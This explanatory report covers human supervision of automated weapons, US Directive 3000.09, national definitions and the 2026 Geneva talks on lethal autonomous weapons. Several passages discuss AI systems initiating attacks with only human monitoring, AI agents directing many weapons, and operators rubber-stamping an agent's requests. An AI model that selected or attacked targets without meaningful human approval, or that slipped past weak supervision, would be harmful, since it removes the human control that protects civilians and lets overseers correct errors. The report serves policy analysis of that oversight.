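**Time** to respond has to be long enough for the slowest responses a designer can reasonably expect, not just the average ones. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that detect problems further ahead, because once a warning includes sound or vibration, refining it brings only small gains. For a weapon, the equivalent would be more time between the proposed attack and the last moment someone can stop it. An incoming missile may not allow this, which is the main reason warships have automatic modes.

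**Independent information** lets a supervisor check the machine's conclusion. In the aircraft survey, the harder rounds could hide one of the identifying features completely. People changed their answers in response to AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their analysis of automation bias because participants had no way to verify the advice. An operator who sees only a label and a confidence score is in much the same position. Raw video helps if it is clear enough. A second sensor or a report from another unit would help more because it is less likely to share the first system's error.

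**Training** should include experience of the machine failing. Drivers took over about a second faster on their second attempt, though repeating the same scenario may exaggerate the benefit. None of the 18 studies in the 2014 meta-analysis deliberately exposed people to failures during training, so the losses it found might be smaller among people who had practised handling failures. The cadet study is also encouraging, but nobody has yet repeated it with serving operators under realistic pressure.

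**Workload** determines how much attention each decision gets. Kahn and colleagues report that a US Army corps using the Maven Smart System, a program that combines sensor data and helps identify targets, needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each person in the smaller group was responsible for a hundred times as many. The software may have removed most of the clerical work, in which case the time for judging each target would have shrunk by less than a factor of a hundred. But a commander could also use the saved time to attack more targets rather than to check each one for longer.

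**Authority to refuse** has the least experimental evidence behind it. Participants in the aircraft survey could ignore the adviser without consequences, but a junior soldier may have standing orders to follow it. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation causes the resulting errors, even when the operator is unbiased. Training the operator to be more critical would do little about such a rule, so the organisation would have to change it and accept that some refusals will be wrong.

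Armed forces could test how well crews supervise by inserting known errors into exercises, then counting how many errors the crew stopped and how many correct proposals it refused. Approval rates cannot measure this. The 97 per cent approval rate for Anthropic's programming agent, for example, could come from careful people supervising a reliable agent or from people who had stopped reading the requests.

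## The United States policy on semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense sets its rules for semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in November 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The directive classifies weapons mainly by whether a human operator or the weapon selects the target. It is an internal policy that binds the department and the armed forces under it, and the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

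The directive permits autonomous weapons, including lethal ones, though senior officials must approve those outside a few exempt uses. It does not require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, although people often describe it that way.

### The wording of the categories

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) calls a weapon system autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. Operator-supervised weapons are a subtype whose operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

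The first definition is based on what a weapon can do, and the last on how people intend to use it. Anduril's Altius arguably fits both, because it may be able to choose its own targets but has to wait for approval. To decide whether such a weapon needs senior review, the directive goes by intended use, which owners can change much faster than hardware. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt if its owners don't intend it to work autonomously in any mode. A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous.

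The software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon on its final approach. The operator must still decide which target or group to attack.

The 2023 glossary describes a *specific target group* as a discrete group of potential targets, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flotilla. A general class of targets, or a type such as one model of tank, does not qualify. This directly rules out a category like "any armored vehicle", although Just Security argued in July 2026 that the examples merely suggest such a category would be too broad. The glossary does not explain how far a formation can scatter before it stops being the group the operator selected.

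The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) used the phrase "specific target group" without defining it, so the definition added in 2023 tightened the category. The change to the definition of target selection is harder to interpret. In 2012 it was the "determination" that a target is to be engaged, and in 2023 it became the "identification" of a target for engagement. Determining that something should be attacked sounds like a decision, whereas software routinely identifies objects. The department also dropped "human" from "human operator", but this makes little difference because both versions define an operator as a person.

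### Missiles that find their target after launch

Some missiles launch before their sensors have detected anything. They fly to where the target should be, switch on the seeker and home in on what it finds. The area the seeker can cover when it switches on is called its *acquisition basket*. The directive classes these *lock-on-after-launch* weapons as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets.

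A simplified example shows how much depends on that probability. Suppose a crew fires at a ship 100 kilometres away with a missile that flies at 250 metres per second and receives no updates. The flight takes 400 seconds. A ship moving at 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, could by then be anywhere in a circle with a radius of about 6.2 kilometres and an area of 120 square kilometres. If the seeker has to search the whole circle, and other vessels are scattered randomly at an average of one per 100 square kilometres, the chance that it finds no other vessel is:

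e^(−120/100) ≈ 0.30, or 30 per cent

From 40 kilometres away, the circle shrinks to about 19 square kilometres and the chance rises to 83 per cent. Real crews can improve on both figures by sending updates, avoiding shipping lanes or using a seeker that can tell a frigate from a ferry. But the directive sets no minimum probability, so both shots could count as semi-autonomous if the crew had done what it could. If the crew fired the same missile into an area to sink any warship it found, nobody would have selected a target or a specific group of targets, so the missile would be operating as an autonomous weapon.

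### What the directive excludes

The directive does not cover mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides manually, for example by laser or wire. It also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles, and anything that is not a weapon system.

The directive's exclusion of systems that are not weapons may now matter more than its other exclusions. A program that combines sensor data and proposes targets to a headquarters does not fire weapons itself, so it may fall outside the directive even if its output determines what a missile hits. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat this software as a weapon system in its own right. Under the present wording, a missile could count as semi-autonomous because an officer selected its target, even if the officer chose from a list generated by software.

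### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's general standard requires designers to ensure that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive never defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, US diplomats defended the vagueness in 2016 by arguing that the right level depends on the weapon's operating environment.

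Under the standard, a commander can exercise judgement beforehand by deciding where to activate a weapon, for how long and against what, and doesn't have to control it constantly or approve each shot. Michael Horowitz, who led the aircraft-identification survey, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy when the 2023 version came out. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

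The directive addresses some of the problems that supervisors face. Displays must show operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform, and must give feedback on the system's status. Operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the armed services must certify that operators have had suitable training. But the directive sets no minimum time for an operator to respond, so a weapon with an excellent display could still leave its operator only two seconds to judge an attack. It also sets no required rate for catching errors.

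### How a proposed weapon gets approved

Suppose the US Army wants a munition that searches a valley and attacks any enemy tank it recognises. The Army itself first classifies the munition, based on how it intends to use it. It can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, a panel of officials from across the department, whether the munition needs senior review. If the Army concludes that a weapon is exempt, acquisition rules must require it to document that conclusion before formal development and again before fielding.

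| Intended use | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | No |
| Operator-supervised defence of bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks, equipment targets only | No |
| Operator-supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, equipment targets only | No |
| Autonomous use of non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment | No |
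| Any other autonomous weapon | Yes, before formal development and before fielding |

In 2023 the department added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and extended the exemption for bases to networked defences, where the weapon may be some distance from the base it protects. An autonomous weapon intended to use force against people always needs senior review, but the directive doesn't ban it. A crewed aircraft presumably counts as equipment rather than as a person, so an exempt engagement can still kill people.

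The tank-hunting munition fits none of the exemptions, so the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve it before formal development. They check that the design allows for human judgement, respects the commander's limits on time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need to see test plans and a preliminary legal review.

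Formal development starts fairly late, after a preliminary design review in most smaller programmes, so engineers can build and test early prototypes before senior officials approve the weapon. The second review applies to any weapon the department puts into operational use, even if it is officially a prototype. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research official on the panel. By this stage the Army must have test results, trained operators, a completed legal review and a way to detect changes in how or where the munition is used. The Army must also have shown that it can quickly reprogram the munition if the munition does not work as intended.

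The testing requirements also apply to exempt weapons. Test teams must look for unexpected behaviour, try to break into the software and check that any AI works under the conditions its designers specified. After a software change, they must confirm that the safety features still work. The directive lists jamming, decoys and operator error among the causes of failure. Under the directive, the risk of unintended attacks should be acceptable, but this does not mean that a weapon must never attack anything.

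Approval covers a particular design and use. If the Army later changed the munition's algorithms, target list or operating environment so much that the original approval no longer covered it, the munition would need both reviews again. Commanders in the field must get senior approval before using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that would require senior review.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Under the 2012 version of the policy, three officials had to request the waiver together, but since 2023 any one of four can request it. The 2012 version also stated that the waiver could not cover legal review. The 2023 version omits this exception, but a separate section, which the waiver clause does not mention, requires the military services to carry out legal reviews. The testing rules are also separate, so a waiver should not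 remove either requirement.

### A missile, a ship's gun and the Harpy

The table applies the 2023 rules to three weapons. The Harpy is Israeli, so its entry shows how a US service that wanted to buy the original model would have to treat it.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-on-after-launch missile fired at a ship the crew has picked | Semi-autonomous | No | An operator selected the target, and procedures are meant to keep other ships out of the basket |
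| Phalanx gun with an automatic mode, defending a crewed warship | Operator-supervised autonomous | No | It defends a crewed platform against fast attacks and fires at equipment |
| Original Harpy, searching an area for radars | Autonomous | Yes | "Enemy radars" is a class of target, not a specific target group |

Without the exemption, the Phalanx would need review because it has an automatic mode, even if its crew normally kept it in a mode that requires approval to fire. The exemption depends on the weapon's task, so a navy that used the Phalanx to hunt aircraft far from anything it was defending would probably lose the exemption.

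Just Security calls the early Harpy "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The 2023 glossary strengthens that argument. Under the 2012 version, a military service might have claimed that all the radars in a small area formed a specific target group, but it would now have to explain why they were more than targets of the same type that happened to be near each other.

A crew could perhaps use the Harpy semi-autonomously if it knew of one particular radar and set the search area and frequency bands so narrowly that no other radar was likely to match. That would be difficult over a nine-hour flight, because another radar could arrive or switch on after launch. Even then, a US service that also wanted to use the Harpy for open-ended searches would have to submit it for review.

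### Does the semi-autonomous category let weapons avoid review?

Mark Gubrud, a physicist who opposes autonomous weapons, and the advocacy group Human Rights Watch have objected that the semi-autonomous category lets weapons that find their own targets avoid senior review. The crew of the missile in the table, for example, may never see the object it strikes, and if two ships are in the basket, the seeker selects which one to attack. The missile is still exempt from that review because its crew followed procedures intended to keep the second ship out. If engineers gave the missile a wider basket and more time to search, it would become more like the Harpy, but the directive doesn't specify a search area or flight time at which it would have to be reclassified.

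The services also classify their own weapons. A service that wants a weapon quickly has a reason to call it semi-autonomous, and the working group advises only when a service asks. The 2012 version required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform would not select and attack new targets if it lost communications. The 2023 version omits this safeguard. A weapon built to select and attack new targets after losing communications would presumably have an autonomous mode and need review anyway, but the older rule gave testers something specific to check.

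Horowitz described the 2023 revision as "not a major policy change" and said it was partly meant to make the directive easier to understand. Supporters who spoke to Breaking Defense liked its clarifications, including a flowchart of the review process, and pointed out that it imposed no major new limits on development. These replies address the complaint that the policy is confusing but do little to answer the complaint that it is too lenient.

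A better defence, based on the directive's text, is that weapons that do not need senior review still need testing, a legal review and trained operators. Since 2023, a military service has also been unable to treat "enemy tanks" as a group that an operator has selected. Sending every lock-on-after-launch missile to the three officials would add many long-established weapons to their workload and leave them less time for new ones.

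The objection is therefore weaker against the 2023 version than against the 2012 one. It remains strong for weapons that search for a long time or over a wide area, because their exemption depends on a probability for which nobody has set a minimum. The Pentagon could fix much of this by setting a minimum, or by limiting the area and time that a semi-autonomous weapon may search.

### The Anthropic dispute and the new targeting doctrine

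In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in fully autonomous weapons. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) links the tension to the military's use of AI in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic had drawn red lines around autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The directive could not settle the weapons dispute because it allows fully autonomous weapons after review. Anthropic's limit on weapons is therefore stricter than the department's own policy, although it applies only to Anthropic's products.

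In April, the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed a copy for a report that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from "human in the loop" systems, in which a person initiates actions, towards "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter suggests that the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems" and warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

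The chapter is a forecast, so it does not authorise any weapon or override the directive, but it shows that military planners regard human approval as current practice rather than a permanent rule. When Bloomberg asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The denial may be accurate even though the Phalanx selects its own targets, because such air-defence systems generally don't rely on AI. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports an official's statement that not all autonomous weapons will use AI.

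### The update ordered in June

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, directing the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and then review it every year. The memorandum's wider purpose was to get the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*).

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public statement of the policy. The Pentagon could have made changes without announcing them, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

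Just Security recommended that the update clarify how narrowly an operator must define a target group and how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an attack. The second question is probably more urgent, because the directive classifies individual weapon systems, and an agent might direct many weapons that are each formally semi-autonomous.

### What Congress might change

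Members of Congress proposed several statutes in 2026, which would be harder to change than a directive. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026) describes a bill that would ban three military uses of AI, including launching or detonating nuclear weapons. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would give a human commander the final say over any action by an autonomous weapon, according to Gizmodo's *Democrats Want a Military AI Restriction Law Following Anthropic's Pentagon Fallout*. Schiff's bill comes much closer than the directive to requiring a human in the loop.

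The most detailed proposal to advance is in the Senate's draft of the annual defence policy bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that it would write the existing review process and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. It would also require that:

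- operators can supervise the system, intervene and end an engagement
- fail-safe mechanisms allow manual control
- the system supplies adequate monitoring data and keeps records of how it selected targets
- the department keeps a register of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses

Read literally, the supervision requirement would go well beyond the directive. A weapon like the original Harpy, which nobody can call off after launch, would probably not meet it, and neither might a drone that continues its attack after losing its radio link. Its effect on ordinary fire-and-forget missiles depends on which systems the final text covers. The draft would also ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it otherwise largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

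The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons work against realistic opponents, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A register of near misses could be especially useful because it could record the mistaken attacks that crews stopped, a record that is now missing.

*Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the House draft updated some policies on autonomous weapons but, unlike the Senate draft, did not strengthen the requirements for human oversight. A separate House bill from July would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement. Its co-sponsor Don Beyer says it would ensure that a human decision-maker "always remains in the loop" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). The bill would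 not guarantee this if it only copies the directive's standard.

None of these provisions had become law by early December. The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, but a week earlier the Senate had failed to get enough votes to open debate on its own version. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reported in its *Defense Readout* (2026) on 17 November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. In December, it was still undecided whether the bill would support a new military command for autonomous warfare, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

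If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire and the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both chambers, has to start again. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate's autonomy provisions are based, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

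## How other governments and the United Nations draw the line

According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the most common definition of lethal autonomous weapons comes from the Pentagon's 2012 directive and depends on who selects the targets. Some governments have used other tests, such as whether a machine understands what its commander wants or whether anyone can stop it. Probably no weapon in service would meet the strictest of these tests, so a government that uses one of them can oppose "fully autonomous" weapons and still buy munitions that the US directive would class as autonomous. A United Nations expert group in Geneva spent three years working on a description that every member could accept, and adopted one in September 2026.

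### National definitions with high thresholds

Britain's Ministry of Defence once set one of the highest thresholds for calling a system autonomous. Its 2017 doctrine on uncrewed aircraft described an autonomous system as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without depending on human oversight. A commander might tell such a machine to keep an enemy column away from a town. The machine would have to choose whether to block the road, destroy a bridge or attack the vehicles, and recognise that the order no longer served its purpose if the column surrendered. A US congressional primer held by the National Security Archive describes the British threshold as human-level cognition and contrasts it with the US focus on the operator's role.

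Under this definition, Britain could say it had no autonomous weapons while its warships carried the Phalanx. The ministry's 2022 policy on AI instead required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This requirement does not define autonomous weapons, and in 2024 the government declined a House of Lords committee's request to adopt a definition. In Geneva, British diplomats have since argued for wording based on what a weapon can do.

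France bans fully autonomous lethal weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones, according to *‘A moral red line’*, an AFP report in Arab News. In 2021 France's Defence Ethics Committee described a fully autonomous weapon as one that could change its own operating rules beyond the limits set for it and act without any assessment by commanders. A partially autonomous weapon may identify and engage targets by itself if a commander has assessed the situation and set limits on time, area and conditions. Some weapons that France calls partially autonomous would therefore be autonomous under US policy. Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien, of the French defence ministry's AI agency, told AFP that a commander always has "appropriate control", but that its scope varies with the system and the situation.

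China divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. In a working paper it gave the Geneva group in 2022, an unacceptable weapon has at least five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- No person intervenes at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills indiscriminately.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

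An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time. The original Harpy seems to fit neither description. It is not acceptable because nobody can call it off after launch. But it lacks at least the last two characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, because it follows fixed rules and targets one kind of military equipment. A ban on weapons with all five characteristics would add little to existing law, which already prohibits indiscriminate weapons.

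The table applies these definitions, and those of the United States and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), to three existing weapons. The British, French and Chinese entries are judgements based on the published criteria.

| Definition | Main test | Original Harpy | Phalanx in automatic mode | Pressure mine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2017 | Understands higher-level intent | No | No | No |
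| France, "fully autonomous" | Can change its own rules beyond set limits | No | No | No |
| China, "unacceptable" | Has all five characteristics | No | No | No |
| United States, 2023 | Can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Yes | Yes | Not covered |
| ICRC | Selects targets and applies force without human intervention after activation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The high thresholds identify machines that would be especially hard to control. But a treaty that used one would ban weapons nobody has built yet without regulating the munitions that already search for their own targets.

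### From the rolling text to paragraph 25

The Geneva group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus. A single country can block a text, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as the talks went on. The group met for 30 days over three years, he told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026.

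Paragraph 25 of that report, document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, contains what the group calls a characterization of lethal autonomous weapons. The legal scholar Aurel Sari quotes it in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). It describes such a weapon as a set of parts, including at least one weapon, "operating together". The set must be able to identify, select and engage a target with deadly effect, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

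Earlier versions differed in ways that affect which weapons count. Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the wording that the group provisionally accepted in November 2024, and the December 2025 version comes from the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025).

| Version | How the parts belong together | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | "Integrated combination" | Its parts enable it "to identify and/or select, and engage a target" |
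| December 2025 | "Functionally integrated combination" | It "can identify, select, and engage a target" |
| Chair's proposal, 31 August 2026 | Parts that "operate together" | They do so "to identify, select, and engage" with lethal force |
| Adopted, 4 September 2026 | Parts "operating together" | It "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills |

In the 2024 version, a system could qualify if it engaged targets and either identified or selected them. From December 2025, it had to identify, select and engage them. Suppose an analyst identifies six vehicles in different places as enemy tanks, and a munition then picks which ones to attack. The munition selects and engages the targets, but its owner could argue that it falls outside the definition because a person identified them. The US and ICRC definitions leave less room for that argument because neither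 makes identification a separate requirement.

At the final session, delegates also argued over whether the text should say that the system "can" identify targets or that its parts work together "to" identify them. In the transcript of 1 September, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel preferred "to" because it tied the components more closely to the functions. Britain had proposed keeping "can", and Germany, Norway, Canada and others agreed. Ireland had warned the day before, in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), that wording about what a system is designed to do would create a loophole. The final phrase, "is capable of", is closer to Britain's preference. The UN's transcripts are automatic and unofficial, and contain mistakes (one apparently renders "designed to" as "design 2"), so their substance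 is more reliable than their exact words.

Several delegations, including Israel, South Korea and Greece, wanted the main sentence of the characterization to mention lethal force. Belgium feared that this would exclude cyber weapons and less-than-lethal weapons. As a compromise, the main sentence refers to loss of life, but a sub-paragraph says that a system is not excluded merely because it can be used to injure people or damage objects. A munition that could kill a radar's crew would count even when it hit an unattended radar, but a jammer that could not kill anyone probably would not.

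Sari thinks the change from "functionally integrated" to "operating together" may have widened the definition. A weather station can send data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the older wording seemed to exclude the station. In a network of sensors, software and weapons, the parts that find and attack a target may change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording could include a sensor or program simply because it can contribute to an attack. States might then have to conduct legal reviews of such equipment as part of a weapon. The chair, however, told delegates that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning".

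Even on Sari's reading, paragraph 25 would not cover a targeting program whose proposals always go to a person and then to a weapon that cannot choose targets by itself. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that the scope of the talks was "very narrow" for this reason. He cited the 2026 war against Iran, in which US forces attacked as many as 1,000 targets a day, as an example of AI's growing role in generating targets.

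### Targets that people determined themselves

Paragraph 25 also excludes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". The system still counts if they have only described a set of potential targets or their characteristics. The scope of the exclusion depends largely on how loosely an army can define a group.

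Norway suggested a narrow reading of "specific group". A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group because the tanks are together in space and time. Three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield would not be, even if someone had identified each of them. Vehicles would also not form a specific group just because they belong to the enemy.

Bangladesh and Panama wanted the text to refer to a "group of specific targets" instead, which Bangladesh argued would make clear that a person had determined each target in the group. The word order matters if, for example, a civilian lorry joins the convoy. Under the wording the group kept, the weapon could pick vehicles from the convoy and still be excluded, although its user would still have to follow the ordinary rules against attacking civilians. South Korea considered a second "specific" redundant, and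 Spain thought the text already had that meaning.

Ireland and Brazil were more concerned about time. Ireland argued that an operator's original assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. Delegates considered applying the exclusion only if people had also determined the moment, timing or circumstances of the engagement. Without such a condition, a munition that searched for a convoy for six hours would be excluded just like one that arrived within a minute. Israel opposed a reference to the moment because it thought the critical judgement was the choice of target. China objected that passively triggered weapons have existed since the First World War and that their users can never know the exact moment of engagement, so the condition would deny the exclusion to many weapons it considers non-autonomous. Singapore suggested requiring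 users to take account of the "anticipated circumstances" because nobody can determine the actual ones.

Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair recorded two understandings, according to another automatic and unofficial United Nations transcript:

- The characterization depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its designers intended it for and whatever its primary function. The group had considered proposals based on purpose or function and had not adopted them.
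- A specific group of targets is one that the personnel "have themselves determined", such as a particular formation. If the system decides which objects to attack within a category or class, it still counts.

The second understanding is close to the Pentagon's 2023 definition of a specific target group. The understandings are not part of paragraph 25, and a government could later give them little weight. But no delegation disputed them when the chair invited comments. Only Türkiye spoke, and it said the characterization was descriptive and did not prejudge any future understanding.

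### A weapon that can select targets but has orders not to

The chair emphasizes capability, while US policy defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended to" engage, but the exclusion for targets that people determine narrows this difference. Anduril's Altius drone is a useful test case because it may be able to choose targets, but its operators have to approve each attack.

| How the drone is used | US policy | Paragraph 25, on the chair's understanding |
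|---|---|---|
| An operator picks one vehicle, and the drone attacks it | Semi-autonomous, if its owners intend no autonomous mode | Capable of autonomous attack, but probably excluded because a person determined the target |
| Software proposes a vehicle, and an operator approves | Semi-autonomous, if approval counts as selection | Unclear, because the operator may not have determined the target personally |
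| Software searches an area and attacks any tank | Autonomous | Included |

The United States' *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a statement to the Geneva group, gives a similar example. A missile that can recognise tanks is semi-autonomous if an operator identifies a specific tank and fires at it, but it could be classified as autonomous if the operator sends it to loiter and find a tank. The Geneva exclusion also seems to depend on the particular attack, even though the chair's test starts from capability.

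The two approaches differ more before an attack. When a drone that can select targets is still in storage, nobody has determined a target, so its capability should bring it under the Geneva text's provisions on testing and legal review. US policy also requires testing and a legal review, but the drone's owners can avoid senior approval if they don't intend to use it autonomously. Because a commander can withdraw an order that forbids autonomous attacks, capability seems a better guide than intended use when a government decides which weapons to examine.

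However, capability can be hard to establish. A drone that lacks the software to choose targets might receive it in an update the next day. Paragraph 25 does not clearly settle whether an outsider should judge the hardware, the installed program or the settings that the crew can reach. An owner's declared intention is easier to record than capability, but outsiders have more difficulty trusting it.

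In a 2024 submission, the United States defended its definitions on the grounds that they depend on what a machine does rather than how sophisticated it is. It said they were meant to describe weapons like Aegis and Phalanx, which had been used for decades "without controversy". A definition based on function is less likely to become obsolete than one that requires human-level understanding. But these weapons have a less reassuring record than the submission implies, since the Vincennes was an Aegis ship and the Jarrett's Phalanx hit the Missouri.

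### What human control requires

The December 2025 rolling text states that *context-appropriate human judgement and control* is needed to keep the use and effects of autonomous weapons within international law. It says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon can undertake autonomously, but it does not require a person to approve each attack.

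A simplified example shows how these limits work. Suppose that civilian vehicles a munition would mistake for its target appear at random, on average once an hour in every 100 square kilometres. If it searches 50 square kilometres for six hours, it can expect three false matches, and the chance of avoiding them all is:

e^(−0.01 × 50 × 6) = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05, or 5 per cent

If the crew limits the search to 10 square kilometres and one hour, the chance rises to about 90 per cent. Restricting the type of target could reduce the rate of false matches, since fewer civilian objects look like an air-defence radar than like a lorry. A cap on engagements limits how many mistakes can follow the first, but does not make the first less likely.

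People set these limits before the weapon starts searching, so unlike live supervision, the limits do not depend on an operator noticing a mistake within seconds or keeping a radio link. However, the text contains no figures, so an army could call a six-hour search context-appropriate if it thought the area was empty enough.

Other measures in the December text cover what happens after a weapon is activated. It should not significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should be able to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. A munition with a self-destruct timer might therefore satisfy the measure even if nobody could call off its attack. The text also calls for understandable displays and training, and for states to reduce automation bias "as much as possible",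 but it gives no method or test.

States disagree about how much these measures add to existing law. Before the adoption on 4 September, Türkiye, whose company STM makes the Kargu-2, explained how it read the report:

- References to control and human judgement create no standard beyond existing humanitarian law, and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use.
- A weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has already authorised, including navigation and self-protection.
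- Passages that use "must" reflect each state's existing obligations and create no new ones. Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war that also requires legal reviews of new weapons.
- The report should not become the basis for a binding treaty, and does not require anyone to share source code or training data.

Türkiye's point about constant control fits the December text, which relies heavily on limits set in advance. Türkiye also claims that the requirement adds nothing to existing law, which would make the list of measures much weaker. If a commander set a wide search area and a long duration, Türkiye could assess the attack only under the general rules that apply to every weapon, without treating the failure to narrow those limits as a separate breach.

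The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supported the July draft, including the characterization, as a basis for negotiations, but proposed two additions, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profiles represent people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not pose a significant risk to civilians or to soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police forces or criminals would acquire these weapons.

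The second addition would restrict autonomous weapons to *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone uses them at a particular time. An army might use a civilian bus to carry soldiers in the morning and return it to ordinary service by the afternoon. A munition with the bus in its target profile could then attack civilians. A warship's status is much less likely to change while a munition is searching for it. Earlier rolling texts included a similar restriction, but the July draft dropped it.

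A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not protect people inside a tank or beside a radar, because the target would be the equipment. It would still prohibit anti-personnel mines and munitions that search for and attack individual soldiers. US policy permits such munitions after senior review.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the group's final report as "significantly watered down". Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Austria still considered the agreed elements a solid basis for negotiations.

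### The November 2026 Review Conference

The convention's parties hold a review conference about every five years. The one in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 had to decide what to do with the expert group's report. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed that states negotiate a "draft protocol" by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had asked for a faster timetable, with 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

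On 29 October, 163 countries voted in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly for a resolution that the ICRC describes as a call to negotiate an instrument. A majority can pass a resolution there, but it cannot overrule objectors within the convention. By the middle of the Geneva conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for additional restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control.

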